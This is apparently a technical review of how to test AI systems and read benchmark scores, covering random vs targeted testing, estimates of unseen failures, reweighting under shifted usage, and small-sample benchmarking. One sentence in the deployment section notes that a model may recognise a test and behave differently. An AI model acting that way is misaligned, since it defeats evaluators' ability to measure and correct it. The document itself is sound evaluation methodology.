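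The highest cost at which the systematic technique still wins therefore depends on how much of the input space the tester wants to cover. For a large number of equal groups and a target share x, it is about

c = −ln(1 − x)/x.

This gives about 2 for a target of 80% and 4.65 for 99%. For groups of any size, Böhme and Paul derive an approximate upper bound of 1/(e·x·(1 − x)), where e ≈ 2.718. The bound is about 4.1 for a target of 90%, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41 milliseconds. For a target of 99%, the bound rises to 37, but the true limit in simulations was never above 7.

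If the aim is instead to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time, very rare failures can justify spending much more time on each test. In one simulation, most of the 1,000 groups each covered less than a millionth of the inputs. Random testing found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests. The systematic technique could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find at least as many errors.

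In a simpler example, an evaluator has a budget of 1,000 units to look for a single kind of failure. Each random test uses 1 unit and has a 0.1% chance of finding it, while each targeted test has a 1% chance.

| Strategy | Cost per test | Tests within budget | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1,000 | 63% |
| Targeted, expensive | 50 | 20 | 18% |
| Targeted, cheap | 5 | 200 | 87% |

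The targeted tests are ten times as likely to find a failure, so they are worthwhile as long as each uses less than about ten times the resources of a random test. Random testing takes 1,000 tests on average to find a failure, so even a targeted test that always found one would be less efficient if it used more than 1,000 times the resources of a random test. Experiments comparing repeated sampling with prompt optimisation have measured such resource ratios for language models.

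Böhme and Paul also propose combining the two methods by starting with random tests and switching to the systematic technique when the expected wait for a random test to reach a new group exceeds c. With equal groups, the switch comes when random testing has covered a share 1 − 1/c of them, which is 80% if c = 5. In their simulations, the combination was about as efficient as the better of the two methods, or more efficient. The analysis assumes that the tester knows c and that switching takes no time.

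### Adaptive random testing

Adaptive random testing needs only a measure of how far apart two inputs are, whereas partition testing needs a list of groups. It relies on the observation, which several researchers made independently, that inputs that cause failures tend to lie close together. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) explains that if an input passes, its neighbours will probably pass too, so the next test should be farther away.

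For instance, a programmer might write the wrong formula for cases where two numbers are both between 0 and 10. On a graph with one number on each axis, the failing inputs form a solid square. The original version of the method looks for such regions as follows:

1. Run one random test.
2. Draw a fixed number of candidate inputs at random, such as ten.
3. Measure the distance from each candidate to the nearest input already tested.
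4. Test the candidate for which this distance is greatest and discard the others.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a test fails or the budget runs out.

Chen and colleagues describe an early trial on 12 published programs. In nine of them, adaptive random testing needed far fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure, with reductions of up to 50%. In the other three, failures were scattered as isolated points, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

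Critics, including Andrea Arcuri and Lionel Briand, question whether the saving outweighs the time spent on distance calculations. The method compares each candidate with every earlier test, so the work grows with the square of the number of tests. With ten candidates at each step, choosing 3,000 tests takes about 45 million distance calculations. If the program runs in a few microseconds, a random tester could use that time to run many more tests. Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, acknowledge that the overhead reduces the method's efficiency. They describe later versions that avoid some of the calculations, for example by dividing up the input space, but call for more evidence before industry can rely on the method.

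The time needed to calculate distances is probably a weaker objection for language models. A query and its grading can take seconds and cost money, whereas a computer can calculate 45 million distances in minutes or less. Choosing a measure of distance is harder. An evaluator could use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. These should help if failures cluster by meaning, as they would if an assistant got many questions about children's doses wrong. They would help much less with attacks that depend on a particular string of gibberish, since changing a few characters may stop them working.

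### Estimating what the tests have missed

None of these methods provides a way to decide when to stop testing. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, addresses this with a method from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest will miss many rare species, but can estimate how many from the number of species caught only once or twice. In software testing, each test corresponds to a captured insect, and its species is whatever the tester wants to discover, such as a path through the code or a kind of error.

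The chance that the next test will show something new is approximately

(number of kinds seen exactly once)/(number of tests).

This is known as the Good–Turing estimate. Any one of the tests, had it come last, would have revealed a new kind only if no other test had shown that kind, which means that the kind appears exactly once in the sample. The share of tests that meet this condition therefore estimates the chance that one more test will reveal a new kind.

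Suppose 3,000 random queries to an assistant produce 60 failures, which the evaluator sorts into 14 kinds. Six of the kinds appear only once. The chance that the next query will reveal a new kind of failure is then about 6/3,000, or 1 in 500. Another 500 queries would reveal about one new kind, and the evaluator can decide whether that is worth running them. If only two kinds have appeared exactly once after 6,000 queries in total, the chance falls to about 1 in 3,000.

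Ecologists also estimate how many species remain unseen. One common formula squares the number of species seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. If six kinds of failure appeared once and three appeared twice in the first 3,000 queries, the estimate would be 6²/(2 × 3) = 6 further kinds. This estimate is usually too low, because a sample contains little information about extremely rare kinds.

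Evaluators can also use the estimate to check how complete a list of categories is. If they sort 3,000 requests from real logs into topics and 90 topics appear only once, about 3% of similar traffic belongs to topics not yet on the list.

Böhme tested the approach with AFL, a fuzzer (a tool that automatically generates large numbers of inputs and runs a program on them). AFL ran on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. It uses earlier results to choose new inputs, which breaks the assumption of random sampling, but the estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the number of tests grew. They predict what AFL is likely to find if it continues, not what users will encounter. Estimates from an automated red-teaming tool would have the same limitation.

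Such estimates could also help divide a testing budget. Google's OSS-Fuzz service was generating about 10 trillion test inputs a day for more than 50 projects when Böhme wrote, and gave each roughly the same amount of time. Some projects stopped yielding anything new after a few hours, while others continued for days. An estimate of the chance of discovery would let the service move time from the first group to the second. But if the sample contains no failures, the estimated chance of finding a new kind of failure is zero, even if very rare kinds exist. Forecasting those requires further assumptions.

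### Differences between programs and language models

Böhme and Paul assume that an input that fails once will always fail, but this is not true of most chat models. If a prompt fails 10% of the time, a single run misses the problem nine times out of ten, and a 90% chance of seeing it takes 22 runs. One test therefore can't reliably show whether a single prompt fails, let alone a whole group, so the perfectly uniform groups in their model don't exist.

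The formulas for random and partition testing still hold after this change if each test uses a freshly drawn prompt and p is now averaged over both prompts and answers. Repeating prompts is less efficient for finding at least one failure. Suppose 1% of prompts cause a failure half the time and the rest never do. With 300 queries, an evaluator has a 78% chance of seeing a failure by trying 300 different prompts once each, but only a 26% chance by trying 30 prompts ten times each.

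A language model's inputs are also hard to divide into clear groups. Böhme and Paul assume a finite set of inputs, which a language model technically has because it can read only a limited amount of text. But the set is too large to list, and its natural groups overlap. A student's question about insulin could count as homework or as medicine. An evaluator can assign each prompt to one group by a fixed rule, but still needs to know each group's share of real use to allocate tests proportionally.

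Those shares may be wrong. Chen and colleagues quote the testing expert Boris Beizer on products whose users nobody can predict: "it isn't even random testing, it's arbitrary testing." Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example uses the 90/10 split from old logs, but medical questions now make up 30% of requests. The overall failure rate is still 1%, and all the failures are medical. The ten medical tests then have a 29% chance of finding a failure, compared with 64% if the evaluator had used the new shares. Sampling at random from the old logs has a 28% chance. The even split, which ignores the logs, has an 82% chance, although it would again do worse than a correct proportional split if the failures were in general questions.

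The theory also assumes that the tester can recognise a failure. Suppose an assistant fails once in 1,000 requests, and an automatic judge wrongly flags 1% of its good answers. In 3,000 tests, the judge will raise about 30 false alarms and the assistant will fail about three times, so the first "failure" the judge flags is probably not real. If each false alarm looks like a new kind of failure, the estimated chance of discovering something new will stay near 1% however long testing continues, and the evaluator may never stop. A judge that lumps different failures together makes testing seem complete too soon.

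Metamorphic testing avoids some of these problems by checking whether several answers are consistent, without needing the correct one. For example, a program that calculates sines should give the same result for 10° and 370°. An evaluator could similarly check whether an assistant recommends the same dose when a question is reworded. *PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) extends proportional sampling to this kind of testing and proves that it is never worse than random selection there either. On eight programs and 184 deliberately altered versions of them, this method generally found faults more effectively than methods based on adaptive random testing. However, consistency checks will not catch an assistant that recommends the same wrong dose every time.

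## How a benchmark score changes when real use differs from the test

A team that has found some failures will usually also want to know how often users will meet them, which depends on what the users ask. With wᵢ again standing for category i's share of use and pᵢ for its failure rate, the overall failure rate is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ.

Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of general questions and 10% of medical ones. If 90% of questions are general, its failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If half are medical, the rate is 5.5%, although the assistant hasn't changed. Every benchmark score depends on weights like these, even if nobody chose them deliberately. For example, a benchmark with 500 questions in each category gives every category the same weight.

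An evaluator who has kept the results for each category can correct the score without running more tests by applying new weights to those results, which is called reweighting. The weights can come from logs, and a small sample is often enough. If the true medical share is 10%, sorting 500 logged requests by topic will estimate it with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 1.3 percentage points. Each point of medical share adds 0.09 points to the failure rate, so the resulting error in the failure rate is about 0.12 points.

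### Shifts that reweighting can and cannot repair

Suppose that after launch the medical share rises to 25% and an update raises the failure rate on medical questions from 10% to 14%. Suppose also that a tenth of requests are now photographs of prescriptions, which the team never tested and on which the assistant fails 20% of the time.

| Changes included | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| None: old results, old 90/10 mix | 1.9% |
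| New mix of general and medical questions (65 to 25) | 3.5% |
| Also the worse medical answers | 4.6% |
| Also the photographs | 6.2% |

Reweighting raises the team's estimated failure rate from 1.9% to 3.5%, but it cannot correct the estimate any further. The old results don't show that medical answers have got worse, and they contain no failure rate for photographs, so that rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Even if nothing else had changed, the team could say only that the overall failure rate was between about 3% and 13%.

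*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) presents a method that divides a change in performance in much the same way, into the effects of more frequent hard cases, a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, and inputs that were rare or absent in training. A changed relationship can make an unchanged model fail more often. For example, if doctors revise a recommended dose, a model that still gives the old dose is now wrong.

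The mix of questions within a category can also change. If medical questions shift from colds to children's doses, which the model gets wrong more often, the medical failure rate will rise even though the medical share of questions stays the same. Splitting the category in two would make reweighting possible again but leave fewer tests in each half.

Outsiders often can't tell whether the system itself has changed. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* describes probes of DeepSeek V3 in which behaviour varied between services offering the model, between languages within one deployment, and over time. The probes could not establish the cause, because public documentation did not consistently link the served model to a particular evaluated version. *Operational Alignment* proposes a way to test for sensitivity to such conditions before release. The auditor changes one realistic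 condition of use, keeps the facts relevant to a decision the same, and checks whether the model still follows a stated rule. This can identify a condition that leads the model to break the rule, but estimating the overall failure rate would still require knowing how common that condition is.

### Dividing 1,000 tests between two categories

The mix also affects how an evaluator should divide the tests. Take the original rates of 1% and 10%, and suppose the evaluator has 1,000 tests and wants the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate. With n₁ general and n₂ medical tests, the standard error is

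√[w₁² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + w₂² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

This is smallest when each category's number of tests is proportional to wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), so a category gets more tests if it is common or if its results are variable. For a 90/10 mix, the products are 0.0895 for general questions and 0.03 for medical ones, which gives 749 general tests and 251 medical tests. The table shows the results if that mix is right and if the true mix is 50/50.

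| Split of 1,000 tests (general/medical) | Standard error if use is 90/10 | Standard error if use is 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for 90/10 (749/251) | 0.38 points | 0.96 points |
| Proportional to 90/10 (900/100) | 0.42 | 1.51 |
| Even (500/500) | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Optimised for 50/50 (249/751) | 0.58 | 0.63 |

If the 90/10 guess is right, the optimised split is as precise as an even split with about 250 more tests. If the true mix is 50/50, the optimised split would need about 1,860 tests to match an even split of 1,000. The optimised split does better as long as medical questions make up less than about 16% of use. An evaluator who expects 90/10 but thinks there is more than about an 8% chance of 50/50 would get a smaller average squared error with the even split.

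The evaluator could also optimise for both mixes at once. If they are equally likely, the best split is 401/599, with standard errors of 0.46 and 0.66 points. That is only slightly better on average than an even split, and it requires estimates of both failure rates from a pilot run or an older model.

All of these figures apply only if the evaluator eventually learns the true mix and reweights the results. An evaluator who keeps using 90/10 when the true mix is 50/50 will report about 1.9% instead of 5.5%. This 3.6-point error is far larger than any difference between the splits, so a team with limited time should probably study its users before it refines its allocation.

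Optimising the split saves more tests when the categories are more unequal. An even split needs 1 + CV² times as many tests to match the best split, where CV is the standard deviation of the products wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) divided by their mean. In the example, the factor is 1.25. With 20 categories that have equal failure rates, where one accounts for 81% of use and each of the others for 1%, the factor is about 13. If use turned out to be spread evenly, the optimised split would need nearly five times as many tests as an even one, but here the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. An optimised split is therefore the better choice when the products differ greatly and the evaluator knows the mix well enough to say which categories matter most.

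### Gans's model of benchmarks and deployment

Organisations often choose an AI system by its public benchmark score. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) analyses when this leads them to adopt a system that disappoints its users. "Jagged" means that a system can do well on one task and badly on another that looks similar.

In the model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answers at scattered points. It interpolates for tasks between those points, and its average squared error in each gap is proportional to the gap's length. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where longer spans are weaker. Counting each span once gives an average length of 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they can accept an average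 of at most 6 metres, relying on the simple average would lead them to accept a bridge they should reject.

In general, the experienced average is (1 + CV²) times the simple one, where CV now measures how much the gaps vary in length. The factor is 1.36 for the bridge and 2 for points scattered at random. Doubling the number of known points halves every gap but leaves the factor unchanged. Gans defines reliability as the error a user can tolerate divided by the average error, so relying on the system unchecked is worthwhile only if reliability is at least 1. With randomly scattered points, an organisation that sees a benchmark reliability between 1 and 2 will adopt the system, but its workers will on average be worse off for trusting it. Having workers check the answers is most valuable when the system is almost good enough to trust without checks.

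This version of the model assumes that people use the system most where it is weakest, because long gaps contain more tasks and produce larger errors. For a real assistant, the opposite is at least as plausible, since developers have the most data on common requests and the most reason to get them right. A benchmark with equal weights would then be too pessimistic, as with the assistant that scores 5.5% on an even mix and 1.9% in use.

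The revised paper puts the condition more generally. According to Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, loss in deployment exceeds loss on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation uses most are those the system handles worst. The weighted sum makes the reason clear. The difference between the two failure rates is the sum, over all categories, of

(share of use − share of benchmark) × failure rate.

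This is positive if the categories that are more common in real use than in the benchmark tend to have high failure rates. An organisation can't tell from a single public score whether this is true of its own use. Gans therefore argues that providers should publish scores by task category, so that each customer can reweight them for its own use. The earlier paper also suggests reporting how much scores vary between categories, giving weighted scores for a few typical settings such as office work and coding, and keeping tests of rare, serious failures separate from the average.

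However, category scores are noisier than overall scores. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, covers 57 subjects. If a team spread 3,000 queries evenly over them, each subject would get about 53. By the rule of three, no failures in 53 tests shows only that the failure rate is probably below 5.7%. Moving each category's score part of the way towards the overall average would reduce the noise. The team also needs data to set the weights, and a new product has no usage logs.

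### Accuracy on the line

Reweighting requires knowing something about the new conditions. Some researchers have hoped to get by with less information because of a pattern called "accuracy on the line". If they train many models on data from one source and plot each model's accuracy on that source against its accuracy on another, the points often fall close to a rising straight line (after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%). When they do, the model that does best on familiar data is also the best choice for unfamiliar data.

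Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern partly results from how researchers chose the benchmarks. They studied spurious correlations, which are shortcuts that work in the training data but not everywhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many patients with the condition had already been treated with a chest tube, which was visible in their X-rays, so the model learned to look for the tube.

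The choice of test hospital can change which model scores higher, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of all patients have a collapsed lung. One model detects only tubes, while another examines the lungs and is right for 85% of patients at every hospital. At the training hospital, the tube model is right for 95% of patients, so it leads by ten points. At a second hospital with similar habits, it is right for 90%, so a benchmark that used this hospital would still appear to clearly favour it. At a third hospital, doctors take the X-rays before treatment, so no patient has a tube. The tube model classifies everyone as healthy and is right only half the time.

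The researchers derived the conditions under which a change of data source exposes a model's reliance on such shortcuts, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, which is that the misleading correlation must reverse in the new data or become weak enough compared with the noise. Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading benchmarks, found that most still showed accuracy on the line, and concluded that these are poor tests of robustness to shortcuts. They recommend looking for data from natural upheavals, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations. Their conclusion applies only to testing robustness to shortcuts, so accuracy on the line may still be a useful guide for a team whose future users will differ only mildly from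 its test users.

A benchmark can hide failures even when models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data overall. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models per data set and recorded which new examples each one got right. They then searched for large groups of these examples on which the models that did better on familiar data did worse, and checked each group with models not used in the search.

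For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between models' accuracy on familiar images and their accuracy on the new ones was 0.86 over all the new images, but −0.60 over a selected 77% of them. The sign can reverse because overall accuracy is again a weighted sum. If the model that scores higher on familiar images beats another by 20 points on 23% of the new images and trails it by 3 points on the rest, its overall accuracy on the new images is 2.3 points higher, although it does worse on most of them.

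The result also held when the models used for the check had entirely different architectures from those used for the search, which suggests that it did not arise by chance from searching tens of thousands of images. Random groups of the same sizes kept a strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected groups were not simply the hardest cases. The search found a reversal on about half of a set of online comments, but on only about 6% of a set of drawings and photographs.

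Choosing the images farthest from the training data in embedding space did not find these groups, which counts against relying on distance alone to choose tests for an AI system. It's unclear how much of this applies to today's general assistants. When the researchers tested vision-language models that they had not trained on these data sets, accuracy on the selected groups rose with accuracy on the familiar data, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against interpreting this as robustness, because both sets of images may have been equally new or equally familiar to those models.

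### Tests of the model and tests of the deployed system

So far, the users have changed while the thing under test has mostly stayed the same. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, point out that users rarely meet a bare model. They write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it (such as its instructions, memory, tools and interface), and C is the context, including the users, their tasks and any human oversight. In terms of the weighted sum, C largely determines the weights, while S can change the failure rates themselves.

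In the main example, two hospitals use the same model to answer doctors' questions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. When a doctor asks about a drug interaction, the first system answers at once, while the second waits until it has the missing facts. Any test of the model alone gives both hospitals the same score, so it can't show which system is safer.

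Two outside coders also examined what 16 benchmarks measure. None of the benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user check it, and only one partly addressed whether users can steer how the model works. Using realistic prompts did not solve this. WildBench draws on more than a million real chats but still grades single replies.

In a separate experiment, coders rated 180 transcripts from three models, each under four kinds of scaffolding. Instructions to help users verify answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on that behaviour from 0.42 to 2, the maximum, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 under every kind of scaffolding. An evaluator therefore can't assume that scaffolding will change one model's score by as much as it changed another's. However, the experiment had only about 15 transcripts for each combination of model and scaffolding, so it could have missed a modest effect on GPT-4o.

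The argument shows that a model's test results do not determine how a deployed system will behave. The results are still evidence, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that they are a useful and often necessary proxy. The argument matters more for public benchmarks than for a team about to release one product, because that team knows its own scaffolding and can run its 3,000 queries through the finished assistant. The team would then be uncertain mainly about the context. However, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently, and the team would need to compare test results with real deployment to measure the remaining gap.

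### Whether imperfect tests can still rank models

The best reply is that many decisions require only a ranking. A team choosing between two models doesn't need either one's exact failure rate, provided the better model scores higher on the test.

There is good evidence from image recognition that models can lose accuracy on new data while their rankings stay nearly the same. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compared models on the original ImageNet test and on newly collected images. On one of the new sets, the leading 13 models all lost accuracy, but none moved by more than one place. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews later work with other new image collections, which also found large falls in accuracy but stable rankings. Rankings of text models can be stable too. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark of library-cataloguing tasks, ranked 24 embedding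 models much as two collections of natural data did. *SHELF* set a minimum rank correlation of 0.6 before running three of its four versions of the task, and all four met it.

If one model has a lower failure rate than another in every category, it will rank higher whatever the mix of questions. Otherwise, the ranking can depend on the mix. Suppose a second assistant fails on 2% of general questions and 4% of medical ones, compared with 1% and 10% for the original. The original fails less often overall when 90% of questions are general and 10% are medical (1.9% against 2.2%), but more often when the split is even (5.5% against 3%). The order reverses once medical questions make up more than a seventh of use. Rankings should therefore be least reliable between close rivals with different strengths, which is often the choice a buyer faces.

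Language models sometimes rank differently on similar tests. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports inconsistent rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings became much more consistent after each model was adapted to the type of task, which suggests that some models scored well partly because they were already familiar with it. However, the rankings before adaptation may be more relevant to a buyer who will use the models as released.

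Rankings also become less trustworthy when developers train for the test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Ecosystem* includes a simple simulation in which each score is the sum of the model's true usefulness, any gain from gaming the test, and noise. As gaming becomes easier, the ranking by score matches the ranking by true usefulness less closely.

If a benchmark ranks models in the wrong order for a particular group of users, an evaluator can try to correct the ranking by reweighting individual questions. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) investigates when this works, using weights learned from models whose ranking under the target preferences is already known. But even a correct ranking may not be enough for a release decision, because a team can know that its new assistant is safer than the old one without knowing whether it fails once in 100 medical questions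 or once in 10,000.

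## Replay studies of small benchmark samples

Evaluating one large language model on HELM, a collection of benchmarks, took 4,200 GPU hours (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, 2025). Developers who want a score for every new version can't spend that much computing time on each one. Many researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the full score from a small subset of the questions. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on the subject.

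Researchers usually check these methods by replaying stored results:

1. Take a table of past results, with a row for each model and a column for each question.
2. Set some models aside as "new". The method under test may use all the results of the remaining, "old" models.
3. Reveal each new model's results on only a few questions, such as 50.
4. Estimate the new model's score on the whole benchmark and compare it with the true one.

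No model has to run again, so researchers can give every method the same budget and repeat the comparison hundreds of times with different splits.

The usual baseline is the average result on a random sample. If a benchmark has N questions and a model passes a share p of them, the standard error of a random sample of k questions is

√[p(1 − p)/k × (N − k)/(N − 1)].

For a model that passes 80% of 519 questions, the standard error of the pass rate estimated from a random sample is 3.6 percentage points with 100 questions and about 1 point with 400. This error falls to zero as the sample approaches the whole benchmark, so an elaborate method has the most room to improve on random sampling when the sample is a small share of the questions.

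### How the optimising methods work

Many of the methods use item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It explains each answer by the ability of the person or model and the difficulty of the question. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is ability and β is difficulty on the same scale. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 12% when it is two units lower. An evaluator first fits the difficulties to the old models' results. A new model's answers to a few questions then give an estimate of its ability, and the formula predicts its answers to all the others. The estimated score is the number of correct answers observed, plus the predicted chances for the untested questions, divided by N.

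More flexible versions add a "discrimination" for each question, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Multidimensional versions also give each model several abilities. An agent that analyses data might be good at finding the right table but bad at arithmetic, and a single ability score can't represent both.

Clustering relies on redundancy among questions. If the same models tend to get two questions right, the second adds little information. A clustering method groups questions with similar patterns of results, picks the most central question in each group and weights it by the group's size. If a group contains 30% of the benchmark's questions, the question picked from it counts for 30% of the estimated score.

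With both of these approaches, the evaluator can choose all the questions beforehand. In adaptive testing, the evaluator chooses them one at a time, asking the question with the most Fisher information at the current estimate of the AI model's ability and then updating that estimate. Fisher information measures how much an answer would narrow the estimate. In the Rasch model it equals P(1 − P), where P is the AI model's chance of success, so it is 0.25 when P is 50% and only 0.09 when P is 90%. Fifty questions with a 50% chance of success therefore give as precise an estimate of ability as 139 questions with a 90% chance.

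If each model is tested on questions it has a 50% chance of answering correctly, nearly every model will get about 50%, so the raw result is useless as a score. The evaluator has to reconstruct the full benchmark score from the questions' fitted difficulties, and the reconstruction will be wrong if the new model often fails questions that the older models usually answered correctly.

### Ranking models with ten questions

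Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, studied whether small samples rank models correctly. They used stored results for 366 models on MMLU and for 470 models on three other benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU; BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks; and GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They compared two kinds of random sampling with four methods that use old models' results. Two of the four cluster the questions, Anchor Points by the old models' confidence in their answers and tinyBenchmarks by features from item response theory.

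Earlier studies had mostly reported a single rank correlation between the small sample and the full benchmark. A developer can't tell from a correlation of 0.74 whether the sample will rank two particular models correctly. Yauney and colleagues instead grouped pairs of models by their difference in accuracy on the full benchmark. They found the smallest difference at which the sample ranked a pair correctly at least 80% of the time, which they call the minimum detectable accuracy difference.

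With ten questions, the best method, Anchor Points, could reliably rank models only if they were at least 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, 3 points on MMLU, and about 6 points on the other two benchmarks. The other methods did much worse. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points and random sampling needed 20. Optimising the choice of questions therefore helped a great deal at this sample size, but a developer choosing between two models with similar scores would still learn little.

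The advantage disappeared as the samples grew. At about 250 questions, or 200 for GPQA, random sampling was competitive with the other methods, and all the methods could detect gaps of 2 points or less. At 1,000 questions, Anchor Points was the worst method. Nearly half of its groups on MMLU-Pro then contained a single question, while the largest tenth contained half the benchmark, so a tenth of the sampled answers carried half the weight in the estimated score.

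A rough calculation shows why it takes so many questions to rank two models with close scores. Suppose the models get different results on 20% of questions and their scores differ by d, expressed as a fraction. A random sample ranks them correctly 80% of the time if it has about 0.71 × (0.2 − d²)/d² questions.

| Gap between the models | Questions for 80% correct rankings | Questions for 95% correct rankings |
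|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 88 | 335 |
| 2 points | 353 | 1,350 |
| 1 point | 1,416 | 5,409 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions. The 80% standard is also lenient, since it allows one wrong ranking in five.

Models that a buyer might compare often have similar scores. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters each. With 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to rank two models reliably, but 51% of the pairs were closer than that. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could not reliably rank the 21% of pairs that were within 2 points of each other.

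A small sample can also rank models well while estimating their scores badly. With 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points had a larger average error than random sampling but could detect smaller gaps between models. Evaluators should therefore decide whether they need a ranking or a score before choosing a method.

### New models that differ from the old ones

Yauney and colleagues divided their models into old and new at random, so the new models resembled the old ones. Developers more often want to test a model that is better than anything in their records. Zhang and colleagues replayed both situations with 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using results from at least 84 models per benchmark. For the first, they treated a random three-quarters of the models as old. For the second, they treated the worst-scoring half as old and the top 30% as new. The table shows the average error in percentage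 points when each method could use 50 questions.

| Method | New models similar to old ones | New models stronger than old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Clustering with weights (Anchor Points) | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Clustering with item response theory | 3.3 | 4.7 |
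| Random sample with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the models were similar, nearly all the reduction in error came from using the old models' results, and the choice of questions mattered little. The regression method takes a random sample of questions and uses the old models' results to estimate how scores on those questions relate to the full score. This cut the error from 4.8 to 2.9 points. Searching through 10,000 samples for the best one reduced it only to 2.7, and the established method that combines clustering with item response theory did worse than plain regression.

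Relying on old results made predictions much less accurate when the new models were stronger. In a simplified version of the regression, suppose the old models average 40%, and their scores typically differ from that average by 7 points. A random sample of 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 points, so the best prediction for a similar model is halfway between its sample result and 40%. This accepts some bias to reduce variance, which also helped the pooled estimates in the theory of simple rules. But for a new model whose true score is 80%, the average prediction is 60%. In the replay, the regression error was still 11.1 points with 200 questions, compared with 2.0 for random sampling.

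The last method in the table, augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only one that still beat random sampling on average. It uses predictions only to adjust for an unusually easy or hard sample. Suppose a model passes 60% of 50 questions drawn from 1,000. A predictor based on old models' results expects it to pass 55% of the sampled questions but only 50% of the rest, which suggests that the sample was easy. The adjusted estimate is

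60% + 0.95 × (50% − 55%) ≈ 55%,

where 0.95 is the untested share of the benchmark. If the predictor is five points too low on every question, the mistake cancels in the subtraction. If it can't tell easy questions from hard ones, the adjustment is close to zero and the evaluator is left with the ordinary average.

When the new models were stronger, this method beat random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but only modestly. It reduced the error by about 13% with 50 questions and 2% with 200. When the new models were similar, it reduced the error by 30% with 50 questions.

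Zhang and colleagues also conclude that no method beats random sampling that uses twice as many questions. Their averages support this for stronger models, where random sampling had an error of 3.1 points with 100 questions and the best alternative had 4.0 with 50. The averages contradict it for similar models, where regression had an error of 2.9 points with 50 questions and random sampling had 3.3 with 100. A team updating an existing product may therefore gain something from its old results, but a team with a much stronger model would do better to use more questions.

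All these methods also need results from old models. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes a method that can use incomplete records, in which each old model may have answered a different subset of the questions. The paper proves that this method needs no more queries than methods restricted to questions the models have in common. This makes prediction easier to set up, but predictions from old models would presumably still be less accurate when the new model behaves differently.

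### Meta's analytics agent

Neither of these studies included adaptive testing. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compared it with simpler methods on an agent at Meta that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The developers tested the agent on 519 questions written by analysts, and each full run took about three hours. The study used 574 runs over 52 days, fitting every method to the 287 runs from the first 28 days and testing it on the remaining 287. This is closer to a developer's real situation than a random split.

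Their difficulty-stratified subset is a compromise between simple and optimising strategies. They sort the questions by difficulty with the Rasch model, cut the list into as many equal parts as there are questions to ask, and take the middle question from each part. Every later run uses the same questions. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Method | 50 questions | 100 questions | 200 questions | 300 questions |
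|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 4.41 | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| Difficulty-stratified subset | 3.28 | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| Clustering by past results | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.12 | 1.27 |
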